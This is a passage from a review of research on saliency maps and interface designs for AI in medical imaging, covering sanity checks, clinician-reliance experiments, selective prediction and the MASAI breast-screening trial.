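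Grad-CAM passed both tests. Two other popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. The maps looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. Some other methods gave mixed results. The values in their maps changed, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after randomization had erased what the network had learned about birds.

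Later researchers found that whether a method passes the sanity checks depends on how the tests are run, so a claim that it passed is of little use without those details. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. In a photograph of one bird, maps from a trained and an untrained network may look alike partly because there is little else to highlight. Guided Backpropagation also passed in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), which used chest X-rays and a different pass mark. That study tested whether randomising the network changed a map at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray would.

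Arun and colleagues tested eight heat-map methods on four criteria, and each method failed at least one. They scored how well the maps matched areas that experts had marked, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For pneumonia, the best method, XRAI, scored 0.519. A single map made by averaging all the experts' boxes, and used for every patient, scored 0.465, higher than the other seven methods. A network trained to draw boxes scored 0.596. Arun and colleagues recommend such a network whenever the aim is to show where a disease is.

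XRAI, the method that was best at locating disease, also failed the randomisation test because its maps did not depend enough on what the model had learned. This can happen because lungs, hearts and dense areas stand out in an X-ray regardless of the model's training. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) makes the same point about breast MRI, where a map can overlap a tumour because of the image's structure or preprocessing. A radiologist who sees colour in the right place may therefore overestimate how much she has learned about the model.

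### Malaria slides and models that answer in words

Meske and Bunde (2020), in *Transparency and Trust in Human-AI-Interaction*, trained two networks to detect malaria on a set of 27,558 images of blood cells, then used LIME to mark the two regions that mattered most in each image. A convolutional network reached 96% accuracy and a simpler network 70%. In the paper's examples, the regions marked for the convolutional network usually included the suspicious part of the cell, while those for the simpler network were often irrelevant even when its answer was right. For both networks, LIME often marked the black border around the cell, which should not matter to the diagnosis.

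The two networks' explanations disagreed, but this does not show that either explanation was wrong, because a network that is right only 70% of the time probably does use poor evidence. The marked borders are harder to interpret. The networks may have learned something from the shape of the border, or hiding part of it may have produced an image unlike any in their training data. Meske and Bunde argue from theory that explanations can increase trust, but no users took part in their study. The study is of practical use to developers, who can look through many explanations before release and notice a pattern like the borders, which someone with one slide cannot do.

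Vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words, have similar problems. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, covered each of 256 patches of a chest X-ray in turn and recorded which ones changed the model's answer. A faithful heat map should be brightest over those patches. For three versions of the medical model MedGemma, the correlation between a patch's brightness and its effect was between −0.05 and −0.17, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the maps were almost unrelated to the patches that affected the answer. For another model, LLaVA-RAD, the correlation was slightly positive, but that model gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time, so it hardly used the image.

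Sadanandan and Behzadan contrast these models with two ordinary X-ray classifiers, whose heat maps matched radiologists' outlines better than chance. This contrast is weaker than the main finding, because the brightest point of one classifier's heat map fell inside the outline 37.5% of the time, compared with 44% to 51% for the best method for MedGemma. The covered-patch results also include only the vision-language models, so they do not show that the classifiers' maps would have done better on that test.

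### Can a heat map warn of a wrong prediction?

Even a map that reflects the model may not help users find its mistakes. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* tested this with two networks trained at one US hospital and applied there, at another US hospital and at two hospitals in Vietnam. Both networks' Grad-CAM maps passed the weight-randomisation test. The researchers then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest instead of the background, and used AUC, where 0.5 is chance, to assess how well this separated true positives from false positives.

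For the convolutional network, the heat-map measure had an AUC of 0.48 at the training hospital and 0.62 in Vietnam. A simple measure of confidence, the distance of the model's score from its cut-off, had higher AUCs of 0.65 and 0.69. Adding the heat-map measure to the confidence measures never raised the AUC by more than 0.011, and in Vietnam it lowered the AUC because the relationship between map concentration and correctness had reversed. At the training hospital, predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong once confidence was taken into account, while in Vietnam they were more often right. Staff who had learned at one hospital what a trustworthy map looks like could therefore be misled at another.

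In Vietnam, 57% of the convolutional network's positive predictions were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence would reduce this to 42%, compared with 50% for the half with the most concentrated heat maps. At the training hospital, choosing by heat map was slightly worse than keeping every prediction.

A radiologist can also see whether the colour covers a real abnormality, which this measure ignores. But few maps gave the crude warning people hope for by plainly highlighting the wrong place. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's positive predictions had maps less concentrated on the chest than colour spread evenly over the image would be. Where radiologists had marked the abnormality, the brightest point of the network's map fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists' own marks. The map often misses the right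 spot even when the disease is present, so a misplaced patch is not a reliable sign of a wrong prediction.

A plausible heat map is weak evidence that a prediction is right if the maps for wrong predictions usually look plausible too. Suppose a tool is right on 90% of its predictions, and its maps look plausible for 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a plausible map raises the chance that the prediction is right from 90% to only 91%, so users who feel much more confident after seeing one are overreacting. An implausible map lowers the chance to 69%, which is a useful warning, but fewer than 7% of the maps look implausible.

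### Two experiments that seem to disagree

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested heat maps with 457 clinicians in a randomised experiment on cases of acute respiratory failure. Some predictions came from a deliberately biased model, which for example linked pneumonia to old age. These biased predictions reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when heat maps were added. The difference could be due to chance, but a modest benefit remains possible, since the confidence interval for the benefit of the heat maps ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) fairly cites the experiment as evidence that explanations alone do not ensure appropriate reliance.

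*Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (*European Radiology*, 2026), reports a much larger benefit. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart, first alone, then with an AI's suggested BI-RADS category, and finally with both the category and a Grad-CAM heat map. As mentioned earlier, the researchers moved 30% of the suggestions by one category without telling the radiologists. In half of these altered cases, the radiologists saw the suggestion before deciding. In the other half, they saw it after deciding and could revise their decision.

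According to AuntMinnieEurope, radiologists who saw the altered suggestion first followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) without heat maps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. When they saw it second, they wrongly revised their answer in 61 of 180 cases without heat maps and 31 of 180 with them. Among the least experienced radiologists, heat maps reduced the rate of following a suggestion seen first from 41.7% to 20.0%. That group had only two radiologists, so these percentages correspond to 25 and 12 decisions out of 60.

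According to the same article's headline, AI can make errors "more persuasive", which seems to contradict the results. The phrase comes from a remark by Pesapane about confident algorithms in general. The experiment did not measure whether heat maps make errors more persuasive, and its figures suggest the opposite effect.

The two experiments' results most likely differ because the errors were of different kinds. Pesapane and colleagues altered the suggested category, so the heat map presumably still showed what the original model had responded to. A radiologist who saw a high category beside a faint or scattered map had a clue that they did not match. Jabbour and colleagues used a biased model, and the heat map explained its biased prediction. Errors in hospitals are usually of this second kind, because the program that makes the mistake also makes the map. The mammography result would apply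 more directly to a display fault, such as software that attaches the wrong category to a correct analysis.

The order of the readings may also have exaggerated the benefit. The heat maps always came in the third round, after the radiologists had read every mammogram twice. Their accuracy on the unaltered cases rose from 86.2% without AI to 90.1% with AI and heat maps, but this comparison combines the effects of the AI, the maps and any practice. The raw counts for suggestions seen first give an odds ratio of 0.38, a larger reduction than the adjusted 0.56 and outside its confidence interval (0.44 to 0.71). With six radiologists, the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

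In the earlier mammography pilot, a senior radiologist drew the heat maps by hand, colouring suspicious areas red. The 92 participating radiologists followed both right and wrong suggestions, whether they had no explanation, some or a great deal. But the maps stayed hidden until a participant clicked a button, so the pilot tested the effect of having access to an explanation more than the effect of looking at one.

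### Comparing kinds of explanation

Prinster and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians AI advice on chest X-rays with one of two types of explanation. A local explanation marked the relevant area of the patient's own X-ray, while a global one showed typical images of the suggested condition for comparison. When the advice was right, physicians with local explanations were 92.8% accurate and those with global ones 85.3%. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%.

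Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, summarise this as an improvement in both accuracy and receptiveness to advice. More precisely, accuracy improved when the advice was right, and physicians accepted locally explained advice more readily whether or not it was right, largely without being aware of it. At the rates above, local explanations would still produce more right answers overall for most tools, since the tool only has to be right on more than a quarter of cases. But they do so by making advice more persuasive, not by helping physicians tell good advice from bad.

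Written explanations can be persuasive in the same way. Kayser and colleagues (2024) showed 85 healthcare practitioners chest X-rays with AI advice explained by heat maps, text or both. Text alone led to significant over-reliance, and adding a heat map reduced it. Practitioners may read fluent medical language as the opinion of a colleague who has looked carefully, while a heat map prompts them to look at the image again. How useful an explanation was also depended on its correctness, and on whether its quality matched the correctness of the advice. People decide better when right advice comes with an accurate explanation or wrong advice with a visibly poor one, and worse when wrong advice comes with a well-written justification.

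The clearest benefit from heat maps comes from factory inspection. Senoner and colleagues (2024) had workers at an electronics factory make 9,600 judgments about whether products had defects. Those who saw heat maps with the AI's predictions performed 7.7 percentage points better than those who saw the predictions alone. In a second experiment, radiologists made 5,650 judgments about lung lesions on chest X-rays, and heat maps improved their performance by 4.7 points. Both tasks required people to find a small, visible abnormality in a large image. Heat maps can show people where to look, which makes the prediction quicker to check. The results therefore fit the theory that explanations help when they reduce the effort of checking.

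Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) used HIVE, a method of testing explanations on people, to study four techniques with nearly 1,000 lay participants who classified everyday images. The techniques included Grad-CAM and two that compare parts of an image with learned examples. The explanations led participants to believe predictions even when the predictions were wrong, and did not reliably help them tell right predictions from wrong ones. Judging whether two birds' wings are similar in the way that matters requires knowledge of birds, and participants with that knowledge would have little need for the AI's help.

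Experience also affects who benefits from explanations in medicine. In an experiment led by Susanne Gaube, physicians in internal and emergency medicine read chest X-rays significantly better with marks from an AI, while radiologists improved only slightly, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. The advice was correct, according to the title of Gaube's own paper. The experiment therefore supports the claim that good explanations help people less skilled at the task, but provides no evidence of how well those people would resist bad ones.

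### Trust and preference compared with right decisions

Chanda and colleagues (2024) gave 116 dermatologists an AI system that named the features supporting its diagnosis of a mole, using dermatologists' own terms, and marked them on the image. The dermatologists trusted this system more than the same AI without explanations and felt more confident in their diagnoses. Their accuracy barely changed, from 72.3% without explanations to 73.2% with them. In a later experiment with 76 dermatologists, Chanda and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with AI alone. Concept-based explanations may therefore improve diagnosis a little, but by much less than the trust ratings in the first experiment would suggest.

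Kraft and colleagues cite a 2024 systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, which found that clinicians' trust often increased when explanations were clear and clinically relevant, and could fall when they were ambiguous or too technical. This is useful for designers who want clinicians to accept a tool, but a wrong prediction can also have a clear and relevant explanation. Arun and colleagues mention an experiment in which eye specialists rated Guided Backpropagation highly, although the method failed the original randomisation tests.

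Wagner and Schlippe asked 33 people to rate, from 1 to 5, eight kinds of explanation for chest X-ray diagnoses and the diagnosis alone. They describe the participants as physicians, but 15% were medical students. The table gives the average ratings for six of the nine options.

| Explanation | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
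| Heat map | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Box around a region | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Written report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Chatbot | 3.67 | 2.76 | 2.73 | 2.76 |
| Box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

Participants found the heat map harder to understand than no explanation and thought it would slow them down. They preferred a box with a written report, the format most like what a radiologist would produce.

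The participants also judged one right and one wrong AI diagnosis for each kind of explanation. Overall, half trusted the wrong diagnoses. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses, but even with the favourite explanation, a box and a report, 32% of the participants' diagnoses were false and another 20% partly false. The survey is good evidence of which explanations doctors like, but weak evidence of which ones harm their diagnoses. Each kind of explanation came with only two cases, so its score may reflect how hard those cases were. The participants gave no unaided diagnoses, so nobody can tell how many of the errors came from the AI. Only 12% of them worked in radiology, and many would have struggled with the X-rays anyway.

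People's stated opinions can also contradict their behaviour. Kraft and colleagues describe earlier work by Gaube in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway. This is a problem for research on explanation methods because, they report, only about 20% of evaluations involve users, and only about 5% involve real users doing their real tasks.

Their own experiment belongs to that 5%, although it used recordings of sleep instead of images. Eight professionals marked brief awakenings with the help of an AI that showed either just its suggestions or also its confidence, its cut-off and the signals that had counted most. When the professionals used the AI to review finished work, the fuller version improved the matching of individual events by about 30% over the version that showed only suggestions. Preference was in line with performance, as seven of the eight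 said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none. But the fuller version combined several kinds of information, so the benefit may have come from the confidence figures rather than the explanation of the signals.

### When explanations help

Explanations have worked best when they led people to something they could judge for themselves at a glance, such as a defect on a circuit board or a lesion on an X-ray. A box from a network trained to locate the abnormality should usually do this better than a heat map from a network trained only to name it. Boxes matched the experts' marks more closely in the tests by Arun and colleagues, and doctors in the survey found them easier to understand.

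An explanation can protect people from wrong predictions only if it also looks different when the model is wrong. This may have happened by accident in the mammography experiment with altered categories. In ordinary use, a heat map comes from the same network that made the error, and in tests across hospitals it added almost nothing to the model's confidence as a way to detect errors. A hospital that wants a warning when the model may be wrong about an image should therefore start with the model's confidence, checked on its own patients, and use the heat map as a guide to where to look.

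If the AI is usually right, an explanation that merely persuades people to accept its predictions will raise their accuracy, and so will one that helps them judge those predictions. An experiment cannot distinguish the two if it includes only correct predictions or reports one average over all cases. Buyers therefore need to ask for separate acceptance rates for correct and incorrect predictions, with and without the explanation.

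## Experiments on when and how a prediction is shown

A hospital can change how predictions reach its staff without changing the model or explaining its output. The software can withhold a prediction until the radiologist has answered, hide it if it is probably wrong, draw a box on the image, leave the result out of the patient's file, or make users do some work before they see it. These designs all affect how much people rely on the AI, but most of them affect reliance on right and wrong predictions alike.

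### Answering before seeing the prediction

A radiologist who reads "fracture" on the screen before she looks at the X-ray may search for signs of a fracture and stop when she finds something plausible. Psychologists call the influence of early information on later judgments anchoring. If she records her own reading before she sees the prediction, the prediction can't influence that reading, but she then has to reverse a decision she has already made if she wants to follow a prediction that differs from it.

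In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared showing an AI's output from the start with showing it after a provisional answer. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the output together with the image. The other eight recorded provisional answers, then clicked a button to see the output and could revise those answers. The AI gave a confidence score for each finding and put a red flag beside any that scored 60% or more.

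When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag at once reported the finding 71% of the time, against 65% for those who answered before seeing it. The difference came mostly from findings that did not need urgent care (76% against 65%). For critical findings, the rates were 67% and 65%.

The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's prediction almost never changed their answers afterward. They revised 70 of 10,560, or about one in 20 of the answers that conflicted with the AI's.

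Overall accuracy was 91% for radiologists who saw the AI's output at once, 90% for those who answered first and 94% for the AI alone. These figures are not very informative, because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93%. The results for findings on which experts usually agree are more useful. When the AI was right about these, radiologists who saw its output at once were right 96% of the time and those who answered first 94%. When it was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. At these rates, showing the prediction at once produces more right answers whenever the AI is right on more than two-thirds of findings. But with so few radiologists, the four-point gap on wrong predictions could easily be chance.

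Answering first did not take longer, as both groups averaged just over three minutes an image. But the radiologists who answered first called the tool useful on 17% of images, against 36% in the other group, and rated it lower for speeding up their work (2.5 against 4.2 out of 7). They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they reported something the AI had not flagged (6% against 11%).

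People sometimes revise their first answers after seeing a prediction. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts who had already made an assessment moved it about halfway towards the AI's on average, and they gave the AI's assessment more weight under time pressure. In the mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, radiologists followed altered suggestions about equally often whether they saw them before or after deciding. The veterinary radiologists had to reopen a completed list of 33 findings, while the mammography readers had only one category to reconsider, so the effort of revising may explain part of the difference. Answering first therefore protects people from wrong advice only to the extent that they stick to their answers, but sticking to them also means missing correct advice.

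### Hiding predictions that are probably wrong

Selective prediction is a more targeted approach, in which the software shows reliable predictions and hides the others. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used a simple rule that hides every prediction whose score falls between two limits. A program tries many pairs of limits on images with known answers. It keeps the pair that gives the most correct answers from people and model together without exceeding a cap on the number of images people must read.

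Suppose a model reads 1,000 X-rays for one disease and calls every score above 0.5 positive.

| Model's score | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 500 | 485 | 15 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 150 | 105 | 45 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Above 0.8 | 150 | 140 | 10 |

Hiding predictions with scores from 0.4 to 0.6 removes 45 of the 145 wrong predictions, but also 55 right ones. Widening the range to 0.2 to 0.8 removes 120 wrong predictions, but also 230 right ones. A well-calibrated yes-or-no prediction is right at least half the time, even at a score of 0.5, so a rule based only on the score will normally hide at least as many right predictions as wrong ones.

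The rule that Bondi and colleagues used shows the same pattern on real images. Their model predicted whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal, and the rule hid the predictions for 1,297 of about 150,000 photographs. The model was right on 57.7% of these, so the rule hid about 550 wrong predictions and about 750 right ones. The model was also wrong on 2.2% of the remaining photographs, so the rule left about 3,300 errors in place.

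### What clinicians do when the AI is silent

Hiding correct predictions matters less if people do well without them. Researchers who estimate the benefit of selective prediction often assume that people read an image with a hidden prediction exactly as they would if there were no AI. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians saw each patient's chest X-ray, history and test results, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or COPD (a chronic lung disease) was contributing to the respiratory failure. A patient could have any combination of the three.

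Each clinician judged three patients without help and then six with scores from a model that used the patient's X-ray and records. The screen showed every score to 125 clinicians. For the other 134, it replaced unreliable scores with the message "the model defers to you". The main results cover only the 28 predictions that the software could hide.

| | No AI | Unreliable predictions shown | Unreliable predictions hidden |
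|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Right treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Diagnosed a disease that was absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed a disease that was present | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Hiding the predictions prevented most of the harm to diagnosis and about half of the harm to treatment. Clinicians still missed more disease than they did without AI, though they raised fewer false alarms. The 35% relative increase in missed treatments was probably not due to chance, but the 18% relative increase in missed diagnoses could be.

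Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing prediction to mean that the disease was absent, even though everyone in this group had to answer a question on this point correctly before starting. Another possibility is that the scores still on the screen made the other diseases come to mind more easily. The order of the cases may also have contributed, because the patients without AI always came first. Clinicians who saw the unreliable predictions missed 44% of diagnoses, nearly as many as those for whom they were hidden, so hiding may not be the whole reason for the rise in missed diagnoses. The clearest result is that, between the two randomised groups, hiding the predictions halved the false alarms and hardly changed the misses.

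The researchers hand-picked the 28 predictions to hide, knowing the correct answers, instead of using a working rule for finding errors. The model was right on only about 10% of the 28, so hiding them removed about 25 of its roughly 35 errors and lost about three correct predictions. No rule based on a well-calibrated score could come close to that.

The results can still help set the limits of a real rule. Mostly wrong predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 10 points, while mostly right ones raised it by 5 (from 80% to 85%). If a wrong prediction does about twice as much harm as a right one does good, hiding predictions helps wherever the model is right less than two-thirds of the time. In the example of 1,000 X-rays, the rule would hide scores from 0.4 to 0.6 and show the rest. Hiding those 100 predictions would prevent 4.5 errors and cause 2.75, a net gain of about two correct diagnoses.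 Also hiding the next 250 would lose about one correct diagnosis. The benefit of a realistic rule could therefore be quite small.

### Telling people that the AI has deferred

Software that hides a prediction can either notify the user that it has done so or not. Bondi and colleagues tested both options on 198 lay people, who looked for animals in 80 of the photographs that their rule had selected. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. Participants were right 58.4% of the time when they saw only the photograph and 61.9% when they also saw a message that the AI had deferred. They were right between 56% and 57% of the time when they saw the prediction without this message, and about 59% when they saw both, as calculated from the published averages.

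The message may have helped by warning people that a photograph was difficult and deserved a closer look. It contains no information about the answer, so it cannot lead people to a wrong one.

The predictions did harm because people and the model tended to make mistakes on the same photographs. Without seeing the prediction, about 70% of people already agreed with the model when it was right, so showing them a correct prediction could help only the other 30%. Only 45% agreed when it was wrong, so showing a wrong prediction could mislead the other 55%. Correct predictions raised accuracy by 5.1 points and wrong ones lowered it by 8.7.

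Being told that the model had deferred did not help clinicians as it had helped the lay participants. Clinicians rated these cases as slightly harder but were no more accurate than without AI. The lay participants answered a single question and saw either a prediction or none, whereas the clinicians saw a list of three scores with one missing. A missing score may be easier to mistake for a "no" when the other two are visible, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

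### Estimates of suppression without live users

Some researchers have used existing data to estimate the benefit of hiding predictions. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, had 40 clinicians read 200 knee MRI scans for a torn ligament, with and without AI. Accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with the AI. Automation bias, defined here as abandoning a correct diagnosis after wrong AI advice, accounted for 45.5% of the errors that remained with AI.

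That percentage represents only 132 errors in 8,000 assisted readings. The AI also corrected 833 wrong diagnoses. The percentage is high partly because the AI prevented so many of the other errors.

Wang and colleagues then looked for scores at which the AI was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them, and estimated that hiding predictions with those scores would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. This would prevent about 55 errors, or fewer than one in every 100 readings. They simulated this result rather than testing it with clinicians, by substituting each clinician's unaided answer wherever the rule would have hidden the prediction. Jabbour and colleagues later questioned the assumption that clinicians would give those same answers when a prediction was hidden. Wang and colleagues also developed the rule on the same readings they used to estimate its benefit, which tends to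 make a rule look better than it will be on new images.

Another approach is to train a second model, called an auditor, to predict when the first is likely to be wrong or uncertain, so that those predictions can be hidden. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, tested auditors on emergency-department records such as vital signs and previous visits, not on images. When the prediction model was better than the clinicians, the combination of clinicians and model, with some predictions hidden, was more accurate than the clinicians alone. This result does not by itself show that hiding some predictions is better than showing them all.

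The clinicians' decisions came from the records, but their responses to the AI were simulated. The simulated clinicians always accepted warnings about certain high-risk patients, accepted 20% of other warnings, and changed their minds only when the AI predicted a worse outcome than they had. They could therefore never be falsely reassured by a prediction, or take the absence of a warning as a sign that a patient was well. This makes the study a reasonable first check on whether an auditor is worth developing, but it does not show how radiologists would respond to one.

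### Boxes on the image and results on file

A box around a suspicious region shows the user where to look, while keeping the AI's result on file leaves a record of any disagreement. A radiologist who wrongly dismisses a warning may have to explain why, so agreeing with the AI can seem safer.

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) tested both features. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. They had no AI the first time. In the other sessions, they saw results of "normal" or "abnormal" that they believed came from real AI programs, but the researchers had chosen them. The results were wrongly "normal" for four patients with cancer and wrongly "abnormal" for eight healthy patients. The researchers excluded from the analysis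 one radiologist who had doubted the cover story.

| Session | Cancers missed after a false "normal" | Unneeded scans after a false "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept on file, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The harm from wrong results is much clearer than the benefit of either design. Each percentage for missed cancers comes from only 20 readings (five radiologists and four cancers), and each percentage for unneeded scans from 40. The drop in unneeded scans from 86.0% to 80.5% when the radiologists believed that the result would be deleted is about two readings. That drop was statistically significant, but the similar drop in missed cancers was not.

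In the session with boxes, radiologists missed 20.7% of the cancers that the software had called normal, down from 33.0% without boxes, a difference of two or three readings. This is surprising because the software drew boxes only on images it called abnormal, so these cancers had none. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other images and left the radiologists with more attention for these. Practice is at least as likely an explanation, since the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time.

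Record-keeping could have a larger effect in a hospital, where a recorded disagreement might have legal consequences like those that worried two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment. But a hospital that deletes the results cannot later check how often its tool was wrong or which errors its staff followed, and it loses one of the few ways to learn how reliable the tool is on its own patients.

### Making users think first

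People who accept predictions without much thought might do better if the software made them stop and think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this, which they call cognitive forcing functions. One made users click a button to see the AI's suggestion, another made them answer before seeing it, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it. The 199 lay participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. The simulated AI failed to recognise the right ingredient in a quarter of the photographs.

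| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The prompts reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but participants still did much worse on these photographs than people without AI. The three prompts did not differ measurably, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over a simple delay.

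Across all the photographs, participants picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with prompts and 56% without. They did better with prompts when the AI was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The averages imply a drop from about 72% to 67%. This is a bad trade-off if the AI is usually right, and many AIs are more accurate than their users. People with an AI did not outperform the AI alone in any of the earlier face-matching studies that Kokje and colleagues reviewed.

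Participants also found the designs with prompts more complex, and those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chose the design its staff preferred could therefore pick the one that protects them least from the AI's errors. Prompts also take time. A 30-second delay for each X-ray adds 50 minutes to a list of 100, unless the radiologist uses the delay to read the image.

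Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether the prompts helped everyone equally. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy demanding mental work made more fully correct decisions with prompts (11% against 2%), while the improvement for others (6% against 3%) could be due to chance. But both groups became much better at picking the right ingredient, the part of the task where the AI made its errors. Motivation may have mattered in choosing the best replacement, which required further work.

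### Asking users to describe the image

Users can also give the model information it would otherwise lack. A radiologist, for example, might enter what she sees or knows about the patient. Gomez, Unberath and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating knowledge imbalance in AI-advised decision-making through collaborative user involvement*, tested a version of this with 28 people who knew little about birds. Participants either asked the AI to name the bird in a photograph or first described at least three of its features, such as the colour of its wings. In a third condition, the AI suggested which features to describe.

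Participants accepted 34% of the AI's answers when they only asked for them, 50% when they chose the features to describe and 48% when the AI suggested features. They did not become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those who chose the features accepted 51% of right answers and 49% of wrong ones, while those given suggested features accepted 47% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones.

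Participants who believed they had contributed were more willing to accept the result, even though the simulated AI did not use their descriptions. A real model might make better predictions with such descriptions, but the experiment could not test that. The finding suggests a risk for any tool that asks for a doctor's input, because the doctor may trust the result more even if the model uses that input poorly.

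The kind of effort people make therefore seems to affect how often they follow wrong suggestions. Participants in the meal experiment had time or a reason to form their own opinion, and they followed fewer wrong suggestions. Describing a bird didn't help people form an opinion about its name, and they followed more wrong suggestions. Fogliato and colleagues propose asking radiologists to write down their reasons when they disagree with a confident AI about a critical finding. This would make radiologists think, but it would also make disagreeing more work than agreeing. It could therefore increase over-reliance unless they also had to give a reason for agreeing.

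### The evidence for each design

| Design | Gap in knowledge it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer before seeing the prediction | Protects what the user knows and the model does not | Mixed: less agreement with the AI among 19 veterinary radiologists, but almost no effect of order in the mammography experiment |
| Hide unreliable predictions | How reliable the model is on this image | Good that hiding wrong predictions prevents harm; weak for the rules a hospital could actually use, which also hide many right ones |
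| Draw a box | Which part of the image led to the prediction | Weak as a protection against wrong results: five radiologists, with boxes always in the last session |
| Leave the AI's result out of the file | None; it changes the consequences of disagreeing | Weak: five radiologists and a difference of about two readings |
| Make users pause or answer first | None directly; it gives users a chance to consult their own knowledge | Moderate for lay people and wrong predictions; no gain in overall accuracy |
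| Ask users to describe the image | What the user can see or knows and the model lacks | Weak: 28 lay people and a simulated model that ignored their descriptions |

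## Trials and records of systems in use

An experiment with 60 chosen mammograms can show that wrong predictions mislead people, but not how often this happens in a clinic or how much it harms patients. Researchers have to study a tool in routine use to find that out. In Swedish breast screening, radiologists find about five cancers in every 1,000 women. In a trial, they read mammograms from this same population, and their decisions affect patients' care. Researchers can measure how much reading the tool saves and follow the women for years to learn whose cancer the radiologists missed.

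Trials usually do not record what each radiologist thought before seeing the prediction. If a radiologist calls a woman back for more tests after the software marked her mammogram, the trial therefore seldom shows whether the mark changed the radiologist's mind. It measures the combined effect of the tool, its users and the way the hospital organises their work.

Clinics in the United States widely adopted an earlier generation of breast-screening software, known as computer-aided detection, that marked suspicious spots on mammograms. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, report that Fenton and colleagues found no rise in the detection of invasive cancers after clinics introduced it. Detection of in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and in some cases never would, rose from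 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, but this change could be due to chance. Other studies found more false alarms and higher costs, and Lång and colleagues conclude that using the software in screening could not be justified.

### The Swedish screening trial

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial, described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a procedure built around commercial AI software. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could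 also display marks around suspicious regions, but were instructed to read the images without the marks first.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) later reported the trial's main result, the number of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that screening missed and doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening.

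| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
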